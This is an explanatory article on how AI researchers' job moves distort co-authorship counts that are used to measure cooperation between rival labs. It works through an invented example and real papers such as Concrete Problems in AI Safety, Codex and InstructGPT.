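# Job moves by AI researchers and the counting of papers shared between rival labs

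## What a paper shared by two labs is taken to show, and how job moves interfere

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish some of their research as papers, which normally list each author's employer near the title or in a footnote. Some are cross-lab papers, meaning that they list authors under two or more competing AI developers, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

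Analysts often treat a paper shared by two labs as a sign that the labs cooperate, but a job move can also produce one. AI researchers change employers frequently, and someone who finishes a project at one lab and then joins another can list the second lab on the paper, even though that lab contributed nothing to it.

### Why author lists attract attention

Much of the interest in cooperation between labs comes from people who worry about AI safety, which means keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that coordinated work on safety would reduce risk more than separate efforts, and that hostility between labs can make a disaster more likely. The labs could keep competing over products while sharing an approach to safety.

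Outsiders have few ways to check whether any of this happens, because contracts, shared test results and conversations between staff mostly stay private. Author lists are public and dated, and a program can count thousands of them.

Most existing counts cover papers shared between companies and universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and reported "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) measured the monthly share of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that had both academic and industry authors from 2021 to 2025. That share mostly stayed between 15% and 25%, well below what random mixing would produce in teams of the same size. Both works use co-authorship as a proxy for collaboration.

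Readers can easily interpret papers shared by rival labs the same way, but the counts are smaller. After adjusting for authorship, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credited 969 papers on generative AI to Google DeepMind, 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. A few misread author lists could change the apparent relationship between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Author lists also miss any cooperation that never leads to a paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of safety papers from three labs, lists unpublished research as a limitation of its method and adds that sharing results can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. A lack of cross-lab papers is therefore weak evidence that labs do not cooperate. A shared paper looks like much better evidence of cooperation, but job moves make that inference less reliable.

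### One invented paper under three dates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at a lab called North and do a research project there from January to June 2023. In August Ben takes a job at a rival lab, South. Their paper on it comes out in October. Two years later Chloe leaves North for a third lab, East.

An analyst could write down any of three employers for each author:

- The **affiliation at the time of the work** is the employer where the author did most of the work reported in the paper.
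- The **affiliation at release** is the author's employer on the day the paper first became public.
- The **current affiliation** is the author's employer on the day someone looks the author up, which may be years later.

The lag is the time between doing the work and releasing the paper, here about four months from the end of the research. A count's dating rule determines which of the three affiliations it uses. A mover is an author who changed employer between doing the work and the date the count uses. Ben is a mover if the analyst uses release affiliations, but Chloe is one only if the analyst uses current affiliations.

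The analyst must also choose whether to count institution pairs or author pairs. An institution pair is two institutions linked by one paper. A paper with *n* institutions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so four institutions make six. An author pair is two coauthors of a paper who are listed under different institutions. A paper with three authors at one lab and two at another has 3 × 2 = 6 author pairs but only one institution pair.

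| Dating rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Institution pairs | Author pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the work | North | North | North | 0 | 0 |
| Release | North | South | North | 1 | 2 |
| Current (in 2026) | North | South | East | 3 | 3 |

North ran the whole project. South and East made no agreement and paid for none of it, but the bottom row links them to North and even to each other.

A researcher's job move can make a paper look shared between two labs even if the labs did not cooperate, so a shared paper alone does not show that they did. Job moves can also distort trends. If staff turnover doubled while the number of agreements between labs stayed the same, a count of shared papers based on authors' affiliations at release would tend to rise, and the rise would look like growing cooperation.

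Moves can hide cooperation too. Suppose North and South had agreed to run the project together, with Ana and Chloe at North and Ben at South. If Ben joined North before October, the release affiliations would show only one lab and no pairs. A mover may also carry knowledge from one lab to another, but that is not an agreement between the labs.

### Wrong records are a separate problem

The release row of the table is accurate, since Ben did work at South in October 2023. A recording error occurs when a database lists Ben at South although he never worked there, or leaves his employer blank. Better records would fix that error but not the problem created by Ben's move.

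Researchers who count affiliations work hard to reduce such errors. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took affiliations directly from the PDFs of 20,549 articles from two large AI conferences, because the bibliographic databases missed articles and omitted metadata. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* checked the effect of papers with unknown affiliations by reassigning them at random, in proportions from a hand-checked sample for each year, and recomputing its monthly figures. Both methods are sensible, but neither would correct the count for the invented paper, where the PDF itself may list "South".

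The count also depends on the rules for crediting and grouping labs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* credited a paper to a lab if the lab's website carried it or if the first author listed the lab. If Ben were the first author and listed his new employer, South would receive credit for North's research. The survey also left out Google Brain, Google's other AI group, until Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023, whereas *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* combined Google and DeepMind under one name. A 2022 paper by researchers from Brain and DeepMind would link two institutions if the groups were counted separately but not if they were combined, even without a recording error or a job move.

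### How long employees stay

The confounder's effect depends on how many people leave during the lag. The most widely repeated figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. Of the employees each company had hired at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Press coverage blurred the definition slightly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the Anthropic figure as covering "employees hired over the last two years", which is a different group.

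These numbers are a rough guide to researchers' behaviour. SignalFire relied on self-reported LinkedIn profiles, which it warns may contain errors or incomplete dates, and it counted all employees, not only researchers. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they had not operated for the whole period. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), on a later SignalFire report, cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was still hard to assess because the companies were so small and young.

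Technical staff may also stay longer than their colleagues. SignalFire (2026), the next edition of the talent report, put attrition at about 9% among engineers and about 13% in sales and design, though these figures are for large technology companies, not AI labs. It gives no new retention figures for individual labs, so the 2025 figures are still the latest in the series.

Suppose ten OpenAI employees finish a project and release the paper six months later, and that staff leave at a steady rate that would keep 67% of them after two years. Six months is a quarter of that period, so each author has a chance of 0.67^(1/4), or about 0.90, of still being there at release. The chance that all ten are still there is 0.67^(10/4), or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one has left is about 63%. At Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80%, that chance is about 43%. The calculation assumes that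 authors leave independently of one another and at the same rate as other staff. It also counts people who go to universities or retire, so the chance that the paper wrongly appears to be shared between labs is lower than the chance of a departure.

SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that moves between DeepMind and Anthropic favoured Anthropic by nearly 11 to 1. If researchers followed the same pattern, a doubtful OpenAI–Anthropic paper from those years is more likely to be an old OpenAI project than an old Anthropic one. Conditions have since changed, and Google DeepMind's hires per departure had fallen steeply by 2026, according to data from the firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026).

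Employment contracts complicate the dates further. Nolan described reports that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they received their normal salary but had no active work and could not join a rival. Such a researcher is still employed by Google DeepMind for up to a year after they stop active work. Their affiliation at a paper's release shows no move if the paper comes out before the clause expires, but may show a rival lab if it comes out a month afterwards.

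### Barret Zoph's employers, 2024 to 2026

Barret Zoph's recent career shows how briefly a researcher may stay at one lab. He has worked on automating the design of neural networks and on training large models. He spent six years at Google Brain before moving to OpenAI, where he became a vice president of research. According to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), he left OpenAI in September 2024 and was chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab when it debuted publicly in February 2025. Mira Murati, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer.

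On January 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rehired Zoph and two other former employees, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) and Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026) both confirm the hires. The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit from Thinking Machines. Kahn and Goldman's article misprints his first name as "Brett" in one place, an error that could lead a name-matching program to treat one researcher as two.

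Zoph left OpenAI for the second time around June 2026, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* described the departure as unexplained. On August 26 he announced that he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, Reuters). The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reports the same moves but says he spent roughly eighteen months at Thinking Machines. The dates in the other reports allow at most about sixteen, even counting from the month he first left OpenAI.

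Suppose a paper described work that Zoph did at OpenAI in the summer of 2024 with a colleague who has stayed there. If it had come out in March 2025, the affiliations at release would have paired OpenAI with Thinking Machines Lab. If it had come out a year later, they would have shown only OpenAI, because Zoph was back. Anyone who looked him up in the autumn of 2026 would have paired OpenAI with Google DeepMind. A longer lag therefore does not always make the count worse, and a total can be correct by luck.

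When colleagues move together, as Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz did, they can add more author pairs than institution pairs to the count. If three of a paper's five authors leave for the same rival before release, their move creates one institution pair and six author pairs.

Zoph is an extreme case, and his moves are weak evidence about the average researcher, but John Schulman also moved more than once. Axios reported that he left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and was chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab by the following February. The Next Web describes the leading labs as staffed largely by the same few hundred people moving between them, but gives no data for that number.

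### What each date gets wrong

An author's affiliation at the time of the work comes closest to measuring cooperation between labs, because it shows whose employees did the research together. It is also the hardest affiliation to establish. Papers seldom state when each author did what, so an analyst has to piece the dates together from notes in the paper, career histories and announcements. Even when the dates are known, an author who moves halfway through may do serious work at both labs with the consent of both. A rule that counts only the lab where the author did more of the work then misses a real link between the two.

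Release affiliations are easier to establish because the release date is public. But using them creates false pairs from movers like Ben, and misses a real pair when an author from one partner lab has joined the other before release. Analysts can't rely on the employer printed on the paper either, because an author who has moved may list the old employer, the new one or both.

Current affiliations are the easiest to collect, but the errors from using them accumulate over time. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper from Google, introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Axios reported that one co-author, Noam Shazeer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in 2026. Nolan had earlier named another co-author, Niki Parmar, among the former Google researchers who had gone to Anthropic. If Parmar is still at Anthropic, an analyst who uses current affiliations will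 count the paper as shared by OpenAI and Anthropic, although it appeared four years before Anthropic was founded.

An invented paper cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because that depends on how long real lags last and on whether labs mark authors who have left. Working out which date a count should use, and what errors each choice produces, requires real papers and outside evidence of who worked where and when.

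## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016): a real joint paper whose authors then scattered

In June 2016 six researchers from two AI labs and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of open research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner or cover up a mess to avoid seeing it.

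The title page lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. A footnote credits Amodei and Olah with equal contributions. The four institutions form six pairs, and there are twelve pairs of authors from different institutions. Three of those twelve link Google to OpenAI, because each of the three Google authors pairs with Schulman.

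Unlike the invented project at North, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did involve two labs. But most of its authors later changed employers, some several times, so anyone who looks them up today will find a very different set of institutions.

### How the labs described the paper

Both labs announced the paper, and each credited the other. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated June 21, called it a "cross-institutional collaboration" led by Google Brain researchers and asked readers to get in touch about future joint papers. A day later, on Google's research blog, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) described a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah added that the Google researchers were eager to keep working with other groups.

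Holden Karnofsky, an outsider who knew several of the authors, gave the same description. He worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In a short post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, he wrote that Google Research had released the paper in collaboration with scientists at the other three institutions (Karnofsky, 2016).

These two announcements are good evidence because they date from the week of release and give the same account of who took part. They still deserve some suspicion, since companies like to present themselves as cooperative, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to credit Google with leading the work if the work had been its own.

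In a recorded conversation, the founders of Anthropic, which Amodei, Olah and several colleagues started after leaving OpenAI, explain how the author list came about. The transcript does not label the speakers, but context usually identifies them. Amodei recalls that he and Olah were both at Google when they decided to write down some open problems in AI safety, partly to put off another project. A second speaker, apparently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously then, so the plan was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable and find credible authors "across different institutions". He also talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

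The mixture of institutions was therefore deliberate and partly for show, since the authors wanted names from several places to give the list more authority. Sharing a byline involves less cooperation than running experiments together. The paper reviews earlier work and proposes experiments, so the labs did not need to share models, data or computing power to write it. Neither announcement mentions a contract or payment between the labs.

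Friendship also played a part in bringing the authors together, and Karnofsky described four of them as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. The paper was still real joint work. Both employers knew about it and put their names to it. In the acknowledgements, the authors thanked the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish, and thanked people at both organizations for comments, including Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google.

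The paper is best described as cooperation between researchers, approved by both labs. It is weak evidence of how the same companies would behave as commercial rivals, because OpenAI was then a six-month-old non-profit funded by donations. Donors had committed a total of $1 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced*, which reproduces the launch notice of December 2015.

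### Schulman was at OpenAI from its launch

The launch notice names Schulman as a founding member of OpenAI, so he had been there for about six months when the paper came out. These dates rule out the possibility that the link between Google and OpenAI arose because he worked on the paper at Google and then changed jobs.

The lag between the work and its release was also very short. The paper's reference list includes a series of online essays by Christiano, accessed on June 13, 2016. The authors were still working on the text eight days before release, and Amodei, Olah and Mané were all still at Google Brain. Apart from one complication with Christiano, all six authors had the same affiliation at release as when they did the work.

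### Christiano's two affiliations in 2016

The title page lists Christiano at Berkeley, where he was a PhD student. According to the acknowledgements, he had support from a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and did "a minority of the work" as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement ends with two names under the heading "Authors", Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman. The paper's title page does not list Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, so the heading must mean the people who wrote the announcement. OpenAI's staff updates from the same period end in the same way, with the names of the employees who wrote them.

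Christiano was most likely both an OpenAI intern and a Berkeley student in June 2016, which would explain why a Berkeley student was writing announcements for OpenAI. In *Team update*, an undated post apparently from spring 2016, Brockman welcomed him to the team and described him as a PhD student at Berkeley. A later OpenAI post, also titled *Team update* and apparently from January 2017, lists him among former interns who had joined full-time. The byline carries no date, so OpenAI could have added it afterwards, but the internship makes it plausible that Christiano helped write the post in 2016.

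The announcement opens by describing "we" at OpenAI as co-authors "along with researchers from Berkeley and Stanford". Christiano is the only Berkeley author on the title page, but he was also one of the people writing as "we", so the announcement in a sense counts him twice.

If each author can have only one affiliation, Christiano belongs at Berkeley, because he did most of his share of the work there. Few papers give enough information to settle this so easily. A rule that credits every employer would also place him at OpenAI. The three Google authors would then each pair with two people there, making six Google–OpenAI author pairs instead of three. Three is the better figure, because six gives Christiano's part-time contribution at OpenAI the same weight as Schulman's.

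### Where the six authors went

Amodei left Google first. OpenAI welcomed him from Google Brain in an August 2016 staff update, and Conn (2016) said he had "recently moved" to OpenAI when introducing him in *Transcript*, an interview the Future of Life Institute published on August 31. He had changed labs within about ten weeks of the paper's release. He stayed for more than four years, until OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on December 29, 2020, and then co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive.

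Olah took a similar route at a different time. In the founders' conversation, he recalls sitting next to Amodei at Google Brain and later working with the other founders at OpenAI, but he does not say when he moved. He then also co-founded Anthropic.

In the conversation, Anthropic's founders trace their close working relationship to OpenAI, where they worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. Some ties were older. Olah remembers working at Google Brain with "Tom", evidently the co-founder Tom Brown, whom OpenAI's update of early 2017 lists as a new recruit. One Anthropic founder had introduced Amodei to Brockman when Brockman was starting OpenAI. A paper published soon after the split by an Anthropic founder and someone at OpenAI could easily describe work they did as colleagues.

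Steinhardt also worked briefly at OpenAI. On an old personal web page, whose newest essay dates from December 2018, he announced that he had finished his PhD and would join Berkeley's statistics faculty in autumn 2019, and that he planned to work at both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI until then. Of two later profiles, LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes his OpenAI job as a postdoc, while SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), on a Singapore government site, describes him as a former research scientist there. Both describe him as now combining a post at Berkeley with running Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

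Schulman stayed at OpenAI for more than eight years. Axios reported that he went to Anthropic in August 2024 and was chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab by the following February. He still held that job on September 11, 2026, when Patel (2026) published an interview with him in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later joined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. The Foundation's announcement describes his work at CAISI in the present tense, so he now has formal duties both in the government and at a company whose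 models the government studies.

Mané is the only author whose career is hard to trace. Protocol Labs Research's profile *Dandelion Mane* describes a research engineer, formerly a software engineer at Google Brain, who was building SourceCred, a project on the economics of open-source software. The surname and earlier employer match, so this is very likely the same person. But the profile is undated and does not mention the 2016 paper, and Mané's current employer is unknown.

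The table sets out the six careers at dates that matter for the count. Entries with a question mark are assumptions.

| Author | June 2016 | End of August 2016 | Early 2017 | Early 2019 | Autumn 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Olah | Google Brain | Google Brain? | Google Brain? | OpenAI? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
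| Mané | Google Brain | Google Brain? | Google Brain? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steinhardt | Stanford | Stanford | Stanford | OpenAI and Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley and Transluce |
| Christiano | UC Berkeley, with an OpenAI internship | UC Berkeley | OpenAI | OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI | CAISI, Alignment Research Center and OpenAI Foundation board |
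| Schulman | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |

### The same paper counted at six dates

The next table gives the count for each of these dates. It lists each author under one main employer, so Steinhardt is under OpenAI in 2019 and Berkeley after that, and Christiano is under CAISI in 2026. The last three rows leave Mané out.

| Date of the affiliations | Institutions | Institution pairs | Author pairs between AI labs |
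|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | 6 | 3 Google–OpenAI |
| End of August 2016 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | 6 | 4 Google–OpenAI |
| Early 2017 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford | 3 | 6 Google–OpenAI |
| Early 2019 | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn 2024 | Anthropic, Berkeley, US government | 3 | 0 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Berkeley, US government | 6 | 2 Anthropic–Thinking Machines |

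After Amodei moved, Google and OpenAI each employed two of the authors, so the number of author pairs between the labs rose from three to 2 × 2 = 4. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time, it rose to 2 × 3 = 6. The apparent link between the labs had doubled in about seven months without any further joint work. Over the same period, institution pairs fell from six to three because Berkeley no longer employed any of the authors. An analyst would therefore report more cooperation by counting author pairs but less by counting institution pairs.

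A move can raise or lower the count. If a paper has *g* authors at Google and *o* at OpenAI, it has *g* × *o* pairs between them. When one author moves from Google to OpenAI, the number becomes (*g* − 1)(*o* + 1), a change of *g* − *o* − 1. Amodei moved when *g* was 3 and *o* was 1, so the count rose by one. If Olah made the same move when *g* was 2 and *o* was 3, the count fell by two, from six to four. Repeated moves in one direction raise the count as the two groups even out, then lower it as they become uneven again. The count falls to zero when the last author leaves Google.

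By early 2019, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably have looked like an internal OpenAI project. If Olah had moved to OpenAI and Mané had left Google by then, five of the six authors were at OpenAI and none were at Google, so the paper would have no Google–OpenAI pairs. Because the dates of those two moves are missing, the count is uncertain. It would be five if only Olah had moved, four if only Mané had left, and eight if both were still at Google. Counting from the title page gives three and requires no research into anyone's career.

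The count for autumn 2024 is also zero, but for a different reason. Schulman had joined Amodei and Olah at Anthropic, so half the authors worked there and none worked at Google or OpenAI. An analyst could have mistaken the paper for Anthropic research with university and government partners, although it came out more than four years before Amodei left OpenAI to start the company. A few months later Schulman left for Thinking Machines, a rival lab. The count then rose to two pairs, because he had two coauthors at Anthropic, even though neither company existed in 2016.

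The total for December 2026 is correct by accident. The paper has six institution pairs, as it did on its release, but almost all the institutions are different, so someone who checked only the total would miss the error. Berkeley is the only institution on both lists, and that is a coincidence, since it employed Christiano in 2016 and employs Steinhardt now.

Christiano's several posts make the 2026 figure still less certain. The definition of current affiliation excludes his seat on the OpenAI Foundation board because a board member is not an employee, but someone would have to add that rule to a program that matches names to organisations. Counting the seat as an OpenAI affiliation would pair him with Amodei and Olah at Anthropic and with Schulman at Thinking Machines, raising the number of author pairs between labs from two to five. Counting every post in the last column of the careers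 table would give seven institutions and 21 institution pairs, again without Mané.

The paper is still a real case of cooperation. Google and OpenAI researchers wrote it together while they worked for different labs, and the title page records this correctly. Their link existed before the job moves, unlike the one in the invented example, which Ben's move created. Assigning the researchers to their employers at later dates first exaggerates the link, then erases it, and finally replaces it with one between other companies. An analyst who knew only that Amodei and Schulman were later colleagues at OpenAI might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the paper as former colleagues finishing an old project, when in fact they became colleagues there only after it came out.

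### Misleading records from the time

Even 2016 records can leave an author's employer at the time uncertain. The revised version of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," released on July 25, 2016, still lists Amodei at Google Brain. He was at OpenAI by the end of August, but no source gives the exact day he started. He may not have moved by the time of the revision, or he may have kept the old label because he had done the work at Google. The label is correct for the work in either case. If he had changed it to OpenAI, the revised version would have shown four Google–OpenAI author pairs instead of the original three. An analyst who downloads the latest version of a paper should compare its affiliations with those in the first version.

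Conn's interview contains a different sort of error. Amodei lists his coauthors with each institution before the name, but the transcriber put the commas in the wrong places, so he seems to say "Paul Christiano from Stanford, Jacob Steinhardt from Open AI before I joined". The paper's title page clears this up. Christiano was from Berkeley, Steinhardt was from Stanford, and Schulman was from OpenAI, which Amodei had not yet joined. The transcript also misspells Schulman's name as "Shulman".

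Anyone who took the printed sentence literally would still count three Google–OpenAI pairs, because Steinhardt would replace Schulman as the only author at OpenAI. The total would be right, even though two of the six affiliations would be wrong and Schulman would have none. The mistake would also be hard to catch later, because Steinhardt did work at OpenAI for a time. The repaired sentence is also useful evidence, because in it Amodei himself confirms that he joined OpenAI after the collaboration with Schulman.

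Personal web pages can be partly out of date. Steinhardt writes near the top of his old page that he has finished his PhD and will soon join Berkeley, but in the next paragraph he still describes himself as a sixth-year graduate student at Stanford. A program could pick up Stanford, Berkeley, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy as his affiliation, depending on which sentence it uses. Publication dates also matter, because the page lists the 2016 paper alongside papers from 2019 without giving his employer at the time of each.

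Descriptions of an author can also make earlier work seem to have been done for a new employer. OpenAI's August 2016 welcome note mentions the paper among Amodei's achievements, and *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a July 2017 blog post, introduces him as a research scientist at OpenAI and one of the paper's authors. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else about the paper could conclude that Amodei wrote it for OpenAI.

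Google's publications site still lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with six names and no affiliations, and OpenAI's announcement of the paper is labelled "Publication". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covered later papers, but an analyst could apply its two tests for crediting a lab to this one. The website test would correctly credit both Google and OpenAI. The first-author test would credit Google if the analyst used the employer on the title page, but Anthropic if the analyst looked up the present employer of Amodei, the first author.

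### Later work between the same people

Some of the authors kept working together after their careers diverged. In the founders' conversation, one of Anthropic's founders says he and Christiano first discussed what became the company's responsible scaling policy in late 2022. The policy ties developing more capable models to tests and increasingly strict safety measures. The founders thought other companies would be less likely to adopt the idea if it came from a competitor, so Christiano designed a version as an outsider. Anthropic announced its own policy within a month or two of Christiano's.

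This was practical cooperation between people at different organisations, but no author list records it because it produced company policy rather than a joint paper. The episode also suggests that knowing where old coauthors now work can be somewhat informative, because people who once wrote together may find it easier to work together again. But the 2016 paper cannot show whether anyone still uses such a connection. That needs separate evidence, such as the founders' account.

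Schulman and Steinhardt did write another paper together, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a new list of research problems in machine learning (ML), such as how to make systems withstand unusual events. The title page places Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and Schulman at OpenAI. The three institutions form three pairs, but of the five pairs of authors at different institutions, only Carlini and Schulman link two AI labs.

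Schulman and Steinhardt were at different institutions when they wrote the first paper, with Steinhardt at Stanford. Both were at OpenAI for part of 2019, but they were at different institutions again by the time the second paper came out in 2021. Steinhardt had been due to start at Berkeley two years earlier. The 2021 paper seems unlikely to be a leftover from his time at OpenAI, because it is framed as a response to the safety problems of recent large-scale models, and its first author was at Berkeley.

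Even if an analyst excludes Steinhardt because he once worked at OpenAI, Hendrycks, Carlini and Schulman still represent Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, so all three institution pairs remain. But the evidence for cooperation between Google and OpenAI is weaker than in 2016. It consists of one author from each lab, without the matching announcements that make the earlier paper easy to interpret.

The 2021 paper also became linked to another institution after its release. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, lists the paper on its *AI Safety Research* web page, but the title page does not mention the center. If an analyst credited the center because of that listing, the paper would have four institutions and six institution pairs instead of three.

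## Codex (2021) and InstructGPT (2022): two ways of labelling authors who had left

Google and OpenAI researchers wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" together, and the job moves that confuse its record came afterwards. OpenAI ran the projects behind two other well-known papers, but several authors had left before publication, some of them to start Anthropic. The Codex paper, about a model that writes computer code, lists these people under their new employers. The InstructGPT paper, about a model that follows instructions, lists them under OpenAI and gives their new employers in a footnote. A program that reads only the main affiliation labels will find a great deal of cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic in the Codex paper and none in the InstructGPT paper.

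### The departures that led to Anthropic

OpenAI announced on December 29, 2020 that Amodei was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which became Anthropic. Staff had heard about his departure at a meeting earlier that month. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a comparison of companies' research output, dates Anthropic's emergence to 2021 and notes its large number of former OpenAI employees.

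OpenAI named only Dario Amodei. Most of the other dates come from second-hand reports in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. One commenter, who had checked LinkedIn profiles, reported that Daniela Amodei left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Others reported, without exact dates, that Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had left or were leaving. Nobody in the thread mentions Jared Kaplan, who also went to Anthropic. But the reports fit OpenAI's account and suggest that most of the group left within about three months.

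Paul Christiano left OpenAI in the same period, though not for Anthropic. Jan Leike had just joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team, which works on making models do what people want. Both papers list Leike as an author.

### Codex: new employers in the labels

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. A version of Codex powered GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. OpenAI's web page for the paper is dated July 7, 2021, a little over six months after the announcement about Amodei.

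The Codex paper lists 58 authors and gives their employers in numbered notes at the foot of the title page. For 53 of them the employer is OpenAI. Kaplan, Joseph, Amodei and McCandlish are listed under "Anthropic AI", and Heidy Khlaaf under Zipline, a drone-delivery company. The notes for Anthropic and Zipline both end with "Work performed while at OpenAI."

The label for each of these five people therefore gives their affiliation at release, and the sentence after it gives their affiliation when they did the work. A person reading the page sees both, but a program that reads only the company's name records only the employer that had nothing to do with the project.

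The problem is worse because Kaplan is one of six authors starred for equal contribution. An analyst who credited only the lead authors, perhaps to avoid overweighting minor contributors, would assign Anthropic a sixth of the paper.

The list also covers a period of heavy turnover. Leike joined at about the time Amodei left, so they may have been colleagues only briefly. On a paper with 58 authors, being listed together is not good evidence that two people worked together.

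### InstructGPT: the old employer in the heading

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes how OpenAI used examples and ratings from people to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. The paper lists its 20 authors above a single label, "OpenAI".

InstructGPT marks Askell and Christiano with a dagger. The footnote reads "Work done while at OpenAI" and gives their current affiliations as Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. If the LinkedIn date is right, Askell had been gone for about 13 months when the paper appeared. Christiano is one of the primary authors, so even a leading contributor can have left long before a paper appears.

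The word "current" in the footnote was accurate in March 2022, but Christiano has since taken a government post. The footnote therefore gives his affiliation at release, and a program that copied it into a field for current employers would be wrong about him.

Another footnote calls the paper "a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team". "Joint" here refers to people on one team at one company. Anyone searching papers for phrases like "joint project" as a sign of cooperation between labs would need to check whether the collaborators worked at different labs.

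### What each dating rule counts

The Codex labels produce 53 × 4 = 212 author pairs between OpenAI and Anthropic, while the InstructGPT heading produces none. OpenAI ran both projects, so the correct figure for cooperation between the labs is zero in both cases. The InstructGPT heading gives that figure without correction by the analyst.

According to its footnotes, InstructGPT had 18 authors at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at the Alignment Research Center at release, assuming that everyone without a dagger was still at OpenAI. That makes 18 OpenAI–Anthropic author pairs. An analyst who updated every author to their employer at release would therefore wrongly count the paper as shared between the two labs, an error that a simpler program that ignored the footnotes would avoid.

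| Affiliations used | Codex: OpenAI–Anthropic author pairs | Codex: Anthropic's share of credit | InstructGPT: OpenAI–Anthropic author pairs | InstructGPT: Anthropic's share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main printed label | 212 | 6.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Release, with footnotes | 212 | 6.9% | 18 | 5% |
| Time of the work | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Current, after four known moves | 255 | 8.6% | 32 | 10% |

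The last row is a partial count, because a full one would require tracing every author's career. It counts Leike at Anthropic, which he joined in 2024, Mira Murati and John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab, and Christiano at the US government. Everyone else is listed under their employer at the time of release. Codex then has 51 authors at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, and InstructGPT has 16 at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. Murati's move also creates 51 pairs between OpenAI and Thinking Machines and five between Anthropic and Thinking Machines.

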